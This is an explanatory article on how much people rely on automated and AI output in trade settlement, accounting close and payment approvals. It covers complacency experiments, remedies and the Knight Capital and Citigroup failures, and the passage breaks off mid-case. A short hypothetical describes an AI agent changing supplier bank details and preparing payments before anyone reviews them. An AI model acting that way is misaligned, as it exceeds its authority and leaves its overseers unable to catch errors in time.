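# Reliance on AI for Settlement and Internal Controls

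## Settlement, internal control and reliance on automated output

Settlement is the final exchange of money or securities that discharges what two parties owe each other. Internal control is the process that gives an organisation reasonable assurance that it will meet its objectives for operations, reporting and legal compliance. Both depend heavily on comparing records, and organisations automated much of that comparison long before current AI systems existed. Banks, brokers and accounting departments now give AI some of the remaining work. The systems match payments to invoices, explain differences between ledgers, draft accounting entries and sometimes carry out the steps themselves. People remain responsible for the result but cannot redo all of the work without losing the benefit of the system, so they have to decide how far to rely on its output, for which items, and with what checks.

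### A securities trade from order to reconciliation

Suppose an investment adviser wants to buy 10,000 shares for a pension fund. The adviser sends the order to a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers and for itself, and the broker-dealer buys the shares on an exchange at $50 each. This step, called execution, fixes the price and quantity, but no shares or money have moved yet. Each side has its own record of the $500,000 trade, and the two records have to agree before anyone acts on them.

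The broker-dealer therefore sends a confirmation, which lists the security, the quantity, the account, the dates and the money due. The adviser, or the custodian bank that holds the fund's assets, compares the confirmation with its own record and affirms it. A central matching service can do the comparison electronically and flag trades whose details disagree, as the US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), explained when it proposed a faster timetable. Advisers often buy one block of shares for several clients and divide it afterwards, so a single execution can produce many allocations, each with its own confirmation. If the adviser allocated 10,000 shares to the pension fund and the broker-dealer recorded 1,000, the trade becomes an exception, an item that the normal rules cannot match or process, and somebody has to find out which record is wrong. At the time of the SEC's proposal, some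 firms still exchanged these details by fax, email and spreadsheet.

Clearing works out who owes what. For the purchase on the exchange, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so neither side has to worry about the other's solvency. It also nets the day's trades, so a firm that bought 60,000 shares of one company and sold 58,000 has only 2,000 to receive.

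Trades settle at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds most US shares centrally and transfers ownership by changing account entries. Each NSCC member makes or receives one net payment at the end of the settlement day. For the pension fund's side of the purchase, the affirmed trade often goes to DTC separately, and the broker-dealer delivers the shares to the custodian bank without netting. NSCC and DTC both belong to the Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which settled securities worth $446 trillion in 2023, according to DTCC's *Clearing & Settlement Services*.

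The adviser then reconciles its list of holdings and cash with the custodian's. Both should show 10,000 more shares and, before fees, $500,000 less cash. A difference may come from a credit to the wrong account or a fee that one side left out, and it is an exception even though the trade has settled.

Firms now have less time to resolve exceptions. Since 28 May 2024, most US trades have had to settle one business day after the trade (T+1) (SEC, *New "T+1" Settlement Cycle*). The SEC's final rule (2023) also required broker-dealers to have agreements or procedures for completing allocation, confirmation and affirmation by the end of the trade date. The European Union will move to T+1 on 11 October 2027. In *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026), the European Commission cited an industry estimate that the change may leave two core business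 hours between the end of trading and the start of settlement. The Commission's answer is more straight-through processing, which automates the steps from execution to settlement without manual intervention. Staff who have to investigate a mismatch in that window have little time to question the software's output.

Faster affirmation has not eliminated failed settlements. DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) reports an affirmation rate of 94.80% by 9 p.m. on the trade date in April 2026, up from 88.39% in May 2024. Over the same interval, the fail rate rose from 2.00% to 2.14% at NSCC and from 2.83% to 3.01% at DTC. Two months are too few to establish a trend, but the figures are consistent with how settlement works, since the seller may not have the shares even when both firms agree on every detail of the trade. Bad data can also stop a delivery, and DTCC lists incorrect or mismatched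 places of settlement among the causes of fails.

A failed settlement costs money directly and indirectly. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/389* (2017), a participant that fails to deliver liquid shares pays 1.0 basis point (0.01%) of their market value for each business day of delay, or €100 a day on shares worth €1 million. The rate for government bonds is a tenth of that, or €10 a day on the same value. If the buyer lacks the cash, the rate follows the central bank's charge for overnight credit. EU law also provides for mandatory buy-ins, in which another party supplies the missing securities and the failing party pays the extra cost, though ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, describes these as a last resort.

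The penalties look small compared with the labour of resolving a fail. Euromoney's *Settlement failures* reports an estimate by Firebrand Research that firms spent more than $96 billion on resolving failures in global equities in 2023. This industry estimate is useful at most for its order of magnitude. A fail can also cause others, since a buyer who has already promised the shares to someone else may then fail to deliver them.

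### The month-end close

Closing the books is a related task that a company's accountants do at the end of each month. They stop recording new transactions for the period, add costs the company has incurred but not yet been billed for, reconcile the accounts, review unusual movements and then lock the period against further changes.

Suppose a company's ledger shows a bank balance of $412,000 and the bank's statement shows $413,800. The accountant finds a $2,500 cheque that the company has recorded but the supplier has not yet cashed, and a $700 bank fee that nobody has recorded. The cheque needs no correction, because the bank will deduct it when the supplier cashes it. The fee needs a new entry, which lowers the ledger balance to $411,300. Subtracting the uncashed cheque from the bank's figure also gives $411,300, so the two items fully explain the $1,800 difference. An accountant under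 pressure could instead have posted a single $1,800 adjustment, which would have made the totals match but left the ledger wrong.

Some countries call closing the accounts "settlement of accounts", so "settlement" can mean either that work or the completion of a trade. A mistake in settling a trade can transfer property to another party, who may refuse to return it or may have passed it on. A mistake in closing the accounts usually moves no money at first, but it changes the reported profit or debt, and lenders, managers and shareholders may act on that figure before anyone corrects it.

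### Internal control in one payment

Banks use the term maker-checker for an arrangement in which one person enters a transaction and another must approve it. For example, when a supplier sends an invoice for $48,000, a clerk enters the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account in the payment system. A manager compares the entry with the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery record, then releases the money or sends the entry back. Maker-checker is a form of segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person or system can both carry it out and approve it. Without this division, a dishonest clerk could invent a supplier and pay it, and a typing error would go straight to the bank.

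The manager's approval is a preventive control because it operates before the money leaves. A setting that blocks a second payment against the same invoice number is also preventive. The next morning, an accountant compares the bank statement with the list of approved payments. This is a detective control because it finds errors that have already happened. Detection helps most when the company can still recover the money, and much less after a transfer to a fraudster who has emptied the account.

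The value of these controls depends on how independent they are. Let *e* be the share of payments that contain an error, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the shares of errors that the manager and then the accountant catch. The residual error, the share of mistakes left after every check, is

*r* = *e* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂).

Suppose that 20 payments in 1,000 are wrong, that the manager catches 80% of them and that the accountant catches half of the rest. Four errors get past the manager and two get past both, a residual error of 0.2%. The calculation assumes that the accountant can see what the manager missed. If both work from the same faulty record, the accountant's catch rate, *c*₂, falls to zero and four errors remain, regardless of how many people sign. An AI system can create this situation without anyone noticing. If it misreads a digit of the supplier's account number, and the manager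 checks the entry against the system's summary instead of the invoice itself, both signatures on the approval depend on the system's reading of the invoice.

Larger organisations also divide responsibility for the controls themselves. The manager in charge of payments owns the risk and makes sure staff carry out the checks. Risk staff set limits, such as the amount above which a payment needs a further approval, and challenge the manager when exceptions become frequent. Internal auditors work separately from both, because an auditor who had designed the approval procedure would be poorly placed to criticise it. The auditors might pick fifty payments from the past six months, examine the original documents and report to the board whether the approvals involved any real checking.

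### What different systems get wrong

Fixed-rule software follows instructions that a programmer or user wrote in advance, such as "approve the invoice if it is within 1% of the purchase order". It gives the same output for the same input as long as the rules, settings and stored data stay the same. It typically fails because a rule is wrong or does not fit an unforeseen case, and it repeats the error in every similar case. Most automation in payments and settlement before the recent wave of AI used fixed rules, and evidence about it does not necessarily apply to systems that work differently.

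A trained predictive model learns from past examples to produce a score or a category. In WatersTechnology's *DTCC Defines Its AI play* (2025), Johnna Powell, who leads technology research at DTCC, said a model could predict whether a trade might fail, so that staff could act before it did. She was describing a possible use and gave no measured results. Such a model normally gives the same score for the same input until its owner retrains it. Its predictions can be wrong when current trades differ from those in its training data, and staff can miss doubtful cases if they set the warning threshold too high.

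Generative models produce new text, code or figures. A large language model, the most common type, can read an invoice and draft an explanation of why the amount differs from the order. It can also misread the invoice or produce a fluent explanation with no basis in the documents. Many of these models choose each word partly at random, so running the same invoice twice may produce two different explanations. Operators can turn off most of that randomness, but small differences in how computers do the calculations can still change the output.

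An AI agent plans and carries out several steps with software tools, with limited human input. If asked to clear a mismatch, it might search the ledger, email the supplier, change the bank details and prepare the payment. A mistake in the search can affect every later step, and the agent may have altered records before anyone sees a result. The same request can lead to different actions each time, because the model can respond differently and the ledger and mailbox have changed since the last run.

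Repeatability helps auditors because they can rerun fixed-rule software on last month's invoice and expect the same answer. With an agent, they need a record of what it read and did. But fixed-rule software also repeats its errors, so a bad rule can misdirect ten thousand payments in the same way.

### Complacency, bias and accountability

Automation complacency means checking a system less closely than its errors warrant, usually because it has been reliable. A manager who has found nothing wrong in 300 payments starts opening only one invoice in ten, although the system still makes mistakes at the same rate. Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. The manager sees a green "matched" label beside a payment and relies on it instead of comparing the payment with the invoice. The two often occur together, but someone who checks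 every payment can still show automation bias if they only read the labels.

Experimenters have observed two kinds of resulting mistakes. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software overlooks a duplicate invoice, and the company pays twice because the manager was waiting for a warning. A commission error is following a system's output when it is wrong. For example, the software recommends a new bank account for a supplier based on a forged email, and the manager approves the change even though the supplier's genuine bank details are in the same file.

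Complacency can cancel the gain from a more accurate system. In the earlier example, 2% of payments were wrong and the manager caught 80% of the errors, which left 0.4% before the accountant's check. Suppose a new system cuts the error rate to 0.5%, but the manager, seeing so few mistakes, catches only 20% of them. The share of wrong payments that gets past the manager is again 0.4%, even though the system makes a quarter as many errors. These figures are invented, and how much people's checking really declines would have to be measured by experiment.

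Trust, reliance and accountability are distinct but easily confused. Trust is a person's belief that the system will perform well. Reliance is the behaviour of depending on a system's output without redoing the work behind it. A manager may trust the software completely and still recalculate each payment because company policy requires it. Another may distrust it and approve 400 payments in an hour because the bank's deadline is near. Inferring reliance from a survey of attitudes would give the wrong answer for both managers. Accountability means having to answer for the result, which can include explaining the error, correcting it and bearing a penalty or a loss. Trusting the software does not reduce a manager's accountability, and accountability may fall on someone who had no practical chance to examine the output.

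Over-reliance means depending on a system for a given kind of item more than its performance on that kind justifies, and under-reliance means depending on it less. A manager who rechecks thousands of correct matches by hand has less time for the doubtful ones, and a manager who overrides a correct duplicate warning pays the invoice twice. The right amount of reliance varies within a single system. A company can sensibly accept a system's classification of a $40 bank fee on much weaker evidence than it would need to let the system release $40 million to a new account. One bad outcome does not prove over-reliance. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000 on small, recoverable payments, a company may reasonably skip the individual checks, even though it will occasionally make a wrong payment that somebody has to answer for.

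## Experiments on how people check automated work

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured how well people supervise automation that is usually right, at first mostly with flight simulators. The participants monitored gauges, not invoices, and the automation was older, scripted software, so the results need care when applied to AI. Their large advantage over workplace observation is that the experimenters decided in advance when the automation would fail, so they could count every failure that nobody caught, which a payments department can seldom do.

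### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Its detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

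After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the varying one. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when steering and fuel management competed for their attention.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, conclude from this review that more accurate systems make people less watchful. Writers on automation often draw the same conclusion from similar results. But the constantly accurate system is both steadier and more accurate on average, so either difference could explain the extra errors. Steadiness alone may be enough to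 make people relax, in which case they could also leave a mediocre system with a constant error rate largely unchecked.

### What an aid gained and what it cost

Skitka described an experiment to NASA in *Automation*, and she and two colleagues published it in 1999. It measured both the benefit and the harm of an automated aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

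The aid gave no instruction at six events and a wrong one at six others. Students with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events with no instruction. Students without it, who had been watching the gauges all along, missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

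The aid nevertheless improved the overall score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it scored 83.03 and those without it scored 71.85. Subtracting these from the totals gives scores of 5.64 and 11.83 on the other twelve events, where the aid was silent or wrong. Students with the aid therefore gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events and about six fewer on the twelve.

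Whether that exchange is a good one depends on how much harm each mistake does. The gain was about 1.8 times the loss, so the students would have done better without the aid if mistakes on the twelve bad events had been more than 1.8 times as harmful as mistakes on the rest. In payments, the difference in harm can be far larger, as with the $40 bank fee and the $40 million transfer in the previous section.

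Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more of the events it did not announce (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more of its wrong instructions (0.66). Excessive trust does not explain the results, because the students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they were similarly pessimistic about its instructions. The correlations come from only 39 students. They answered the questionnaire after the flights, so the feeling that they could off-load responsibility may have been a result of their behaviour as much as a cause.

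### Attention and rare errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explained complacency and automation bias as results of how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks cannot watch all of them closely and tends to give more attention to those that seem to need it. An automated task seems to need less attention the longer it runs smoothly, so the person looks at it less often or looks without comparing the display with anything else. On this account, complacency is mostly a sensible habit taken too far, so Parasuraman and Manzey expected it in experts as well as beginners and did not think practice alone would eliminate it.

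The account fits the 1993 experiment, in which complacency appeared only when other tasks competed with monitoring, but it does not fit later research that also found automation bias in people with a single task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research, which suggests that the difficulty of verifying the output may itself cause the bias. Skitka's students could verify an instruction by glancing at another part of the screen, but an accountant verifying an AI system's explanation of a mismatch may have to open a contract, two invoices and a bank statement, and could skip that work even with nothing else to do.

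Rare errors make the problem worse. Suppose a reviewer clears 400 payments a day and the system gets one in 1,000 wrong. She can expect two errors in a five-day week. If comparing a payment properly with its invoice takes two minutes, checking all 2,000 takes almost 67 hours, or more than 33 hours for each error she might find. She does not have that much time, so she must check superficially or skip some payments. If she misses both errors, she may not hear about them for months, and until then it will seem to her that all 2,000 payments were correct.

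Bankers have begun to describe the same trade-off with AI agents. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business gives the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank might as well have prepared the documents by hand. Hall also points to a commercial temptation to report only the three minutes.

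Laboratory experiments cannot easily reproduce such rare errors. If Skitka's aid had failed once in 1,000 events, most students would never have seen it fail, and she would have had almost no data on how they responded. Her aid was instead silent or wrong at 12% of events. Experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overstate how well people catch rare ones, but they don't measure by how much.

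### Wrong advice from AI

In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, a task from their own work. They did this first without help and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's prediction. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

The experts were more accurate with the AI system, but at a rate of about 7%, they replaced a correct answer they had given alone with a wrong one after seeing a wrong prediction. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the system.

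Counting reversals leaves out a subtler effect. When the answer is an amount, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice,

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final answer. If *w* is 0 the person ignored the advice, and if it is 1 the person adopted it completely. Suppose an accountant expects a legal bill of $40,000 that has not arrived yet, an AI system suggests $60,000 and she records $52,000. Then *w* is 12,000 / 20,000, or 0.6. If her own estimate was right, the advice has produced a $12,000 error even though she rejected the system's figure.

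Giving advice a weight of about one half is reasonable when it is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. In a related statistical analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI prediction influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Month-end work includes many estimates, such as bad debts and costs not yet billed. A log that records only whether the accountant accepted or rejected the system's figure would miss most of the system's influence on these estimates.

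Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The recommendation was correct or incorrect at random.

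In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets did so in 3.9%. Both figures are low partly because they include trials in which the AI's advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

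Military education or training with AI may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the groups also differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has little reason to turn down advice. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, sex, age and experience with AI. But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so no adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from that of the three years between the surveys.

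The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). Members of the public changed theirs in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials, respectively. Telling people how reliable a system is may therefore help only those who know how to use the information.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which people had more time and a more fluent adviser. In the first, 192 people without specialist knowledge answered difficult questions with the help of a 2023 version of GPT-4, a language model that answered 75% of them correctly. The participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. In the second, people read the model's long answers and researched the claims online. After the research, they were more confident in the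 answers, including the wrong ones.

This result weakens the case for counting research time as evidence of checking. A person who already believes an answer can spend half an hour finding support for it. An accountant who searches the ledger for transactions consistent with an AI system's explanation may find some even if the explanation is false. It is more useful to search for a transaction that the explanation would rule out.

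Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people and models working alone. Much of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The strategy works as long as people know things that the model does not. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and newer models are already far more capable than the one in these experiments.

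### Evidence that people do not always defer

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers 37 studies in which people used AI to analyse data or make decisions. Even among studies with the same basic arrangement, in which the system suggests one answer and the person accepts or rejects it, some found automation bias in specialists and others did not.

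One plausible reason is that specialists can often judge a case from the raw data. A doctor who can choose a treatment from the patient's records does not need the system's recommendation and can notice when it is wrong. The protection against bias here comes from knowing the particular item, which a job title does not guarantee. An accountant who has handled a supplier for ten years would have that knowledge of its bills, but not of an unfamiliar derivative contract.

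Ziadeh and Knoche also describe how some overloaded users stop using a system because its output and explanations make the task harder, while others accept its recommendations. Nobody yet understands well why users react differently. A manager who responds to complacency by adding information to each screen could therefore cause both reactions in the same team.

Kahn and colleagues report that under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance in their experiment, with members of the public rejecting correct AI advice in 45.1% of trials and cadets in 44.4%. These figures are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but they count 1,592 trials for the public. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice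 before any were excluded. The trials counted as rejections therefore probably include many in which people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and better than either alone when the person was better. For a payments team, this means a human check can introduce errors as well as remove them. Managers need to know how often reviewers change a correct output, but few approval logs record that.

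### From the laboratory to a work queue

None of the experiments above used accountants or settlement staff, but the task in *Bias in the Loop* (2025) was closer to their work. Researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions in company reports, which resembles checking whether software has copied the right total from an invoice. Each participant saw ten tables, along with a sentence that gave an AI system's reading of the emissions for a particular year. Experts had already established the correct values in a two-step process, so the researchers could score every answer.

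Checking ten tables is still very different from checking a year of invoices. The participants were also volunteers. The researchers invited 3,187 people after an earlier survey, and 1,230 completed the task. Clerks cannot decline the invoices in their queue, so volunteers may check more willingly than staff do.

Some differences between the laboratory and the workplace probably make staff better checkers. Staff know the suppliers, recognise unusual amounts, can ask colleagues, and may lose their jobs over a serious mistake. Other differences make checking harder. Errors are rarer, the work continues for months, and the document that would reveal an error may be in another system. Deadlines add the kind of pressure that made the pathologists' errors larger, and the move to T+1 settlement has left less time to investigate.

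Experiments have found complacency and automation bias in tasks involving gauges, medical images and text, and in specialists as well as students, so a bank should expect some of both among its own staff, though not at the same rates. The 41% of silent events that Skitka's students missed and the pathologists' 7% come from different tasks and measure different mistakes, and neither figure would help a bank estimate how many bad payments its reviewers approve.

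In a survey of 230 US bank professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that most threatened the safe use of AI, American Banker reported. Misaligned incentives came second with 27%. The survey did not measure how often reviewers at their banks miss errors.

### Remedies

*A second reviewer.* The experimental evidence for adding a second person is weak, although this is the traditional answer in finance. In another of the studies for NASA, Skitka assigned 144 students to fly the simulator alone or in pairs. Both members of a pair had to watch the instruments, and the co-pilot was also given multiplication problems in place of a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs were as likely as single students to miss events that the aid had not announced, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions.

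People may put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The experiment involved no automation, so the presence of other checkers was enough to increase errors.

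Under maker-checker, a bank's checker works after the maker and can use other documents. This could make the second check more independent than in these experiments, where the students in a pair watched the same screen at the same time. The previous section's calculation for two checks assumes they are independent, so the second reviewer should start from the original invoice without knowing what the system or the colleague concluded.

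*Training and reminders.* The same experiment compared three sets of instructions. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither the training nor the reminder significantly affected omission errors, but Skitka and colleagues found that training about the errors reduced commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias is therefore too strong for commission errors.

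The difference makes sense because a trained person can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but nothing prompts a check when a warning is missing. A company could reasonably train staff to confirm every suggested change of bank details with the supplier. To find the duplicate invoices that its software misses, it needs someone to examine a sample of the payments that the software did not flag.

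*Accountability.* In an experiment that Skitka's group published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed, and found that making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But they may have been more careful people to begin with, and an employer cannot create that feeling of accountability by adding a name to an approval form.

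When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, some "remembered" seeing indications that the experimenters had never displayed. They had no obvious reason to lie and apparently reconstructed what they would normally have seen. A reviewer who sincerely tells an auditor that she compared a payment with its invoice may be making the same mistake, so a record of which documents she opened, and for how long, is better evidence than her account.

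A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the system's output has something to compare it with. The pathologists and the aircraft spotters both did this, and most kept their answers when the advice was wrong. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much deciding first helped. The pathologists had also made their independent estimates two weeks before they saw the prediction, and may no longer have remembered them well.

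In settlement and accounting, a reviewer who works out the answer before seeing the system's output does the work that the system was supposed to save. This method therefore makes most sense for a random sample of items and for large or irreversible payments. The sample also lets the company measure how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the output, and how often they corrected a wrong one.

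Vendors often offer explanations to keep people alert. The studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed had mixed results on whether this works. Some found that evidence against a recommendation made people consider the recommendation for longer, while others found only extra mental work. Documents describing a model's training and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in one study but had no effect in others. An explanation also comes from the same system as the recommendation, so if both rest on the same misread invoice, the explanation can make the error more convincing.

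Arguments for both answers may work better than an explanation of one. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. They were more accurate than the other participants when the model was wrong, but not overall. Showing both arguments could still be worthwhile for a bank-account change, where a wrong approval does much more harm than a few minutes of unnecessary doubt, but for routine matching it would mostly add reading.

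*Rotation.* In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends moving AI reviews between teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for errors. He argues that familiarity makes reviewers complacent and that outsiders lack it. This is professional opinion, and the experiments support it only indirectly. In the 1993 experiment, detection declined after about 20 minutes, so changing reviewers weekly might be too late to prevent the decline. Rotation also removes people who know the suppliers, which could be a drawback because the more experienced pathologists relied less on the system.

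*Planted errors.* Coney also recommends inserting deliberate errors into AI output and recording how many the reviewers catch. This is a strong method of measurement because it gives a company a list of known errors to compare with the reviewers' decisions, as the experimenters had. A manager could plant 20 errors in a few days, while the reviewer with two real errors a week would take ten weeks to encounter that many, and nobody would know about the ones she missed.

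A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An invoice with an extra zero is a poor test if the system's real mistakes are plausible amounts charged to the wrong customer.

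It is less certain whether planted errors make people more attentive. Participants in the 1993 experiment caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied, and planted errors would create some variation. But reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, or look harder only in the weeks when they expect them. The company must also make sure that approving a planted error cannot trigger a real payment.

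## Knight Capital and Citigroup: warnings and human checks that failed

The three failures in this section involved conventional software and the people who used it, not AI. They are relevant to AI only where a firm uses similar alerts, reviewers and limits to control an AI system. They are useful because, for two of them, regulators established minute by minute what staff could see and what they did about it.

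### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker-dealer that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, took "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until each parent order was complete. On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight had written new SMARS code so its customers could take part. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

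The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated a function named Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function originally counted completed trades and stopped sending orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. The function could still send orders, but it no longer stopped when the parent order was filled.

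Knight began installing the new code on the eight SMARS servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one server. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. Any order with the flag switched on that reached the missed server would activate Power Peg.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, while SMARS was processing early orders. An internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived.

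Once the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The firm lost over $460 million from these positions and nearly went bankrupt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

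As the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automated control connected it to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so staff had to know them. It also produced no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

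Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server, and that monitoring the 97 emails could also have prevented the losses. It faulted Knight for having no firm-wide exposure limit that would automatically block further orders. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one trading group, so it knew the method. The firm paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on controlling access to markets.

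Poor alert design seems to explain the unread emails better than complacency does, because Knight had never made these emails part of anyone's checks. The SEC's order does not say how many similar messages staff received on an ordinary morning, or why they ignored them. The missing limit on total exposure probably explains more of the loss than the unread emails do. A second technician would have caught this mistake, but such a limit would have contained it and many other faults.

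Knight's managers had also missed opportunities to find the weakness. In October 2011, one trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering broadly whether other systems could send wrong orders. In March 2012, the chief executive was supposed to certify that the firm's controls complied with the 2010 rule, but certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar drafting error, and all of them believed that the firm complied.

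### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. Two UK regulators investigated what happened next. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on the main events.

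The trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system because a spreadsheet tool that the trader could have used to build it was unavailable. The system had one field for the order's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the entry created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

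The trader did check the total. The field the trader looked at normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, as the trader expected. This check could not have exposed the mistake, because the figure was the trader's own entry with a minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

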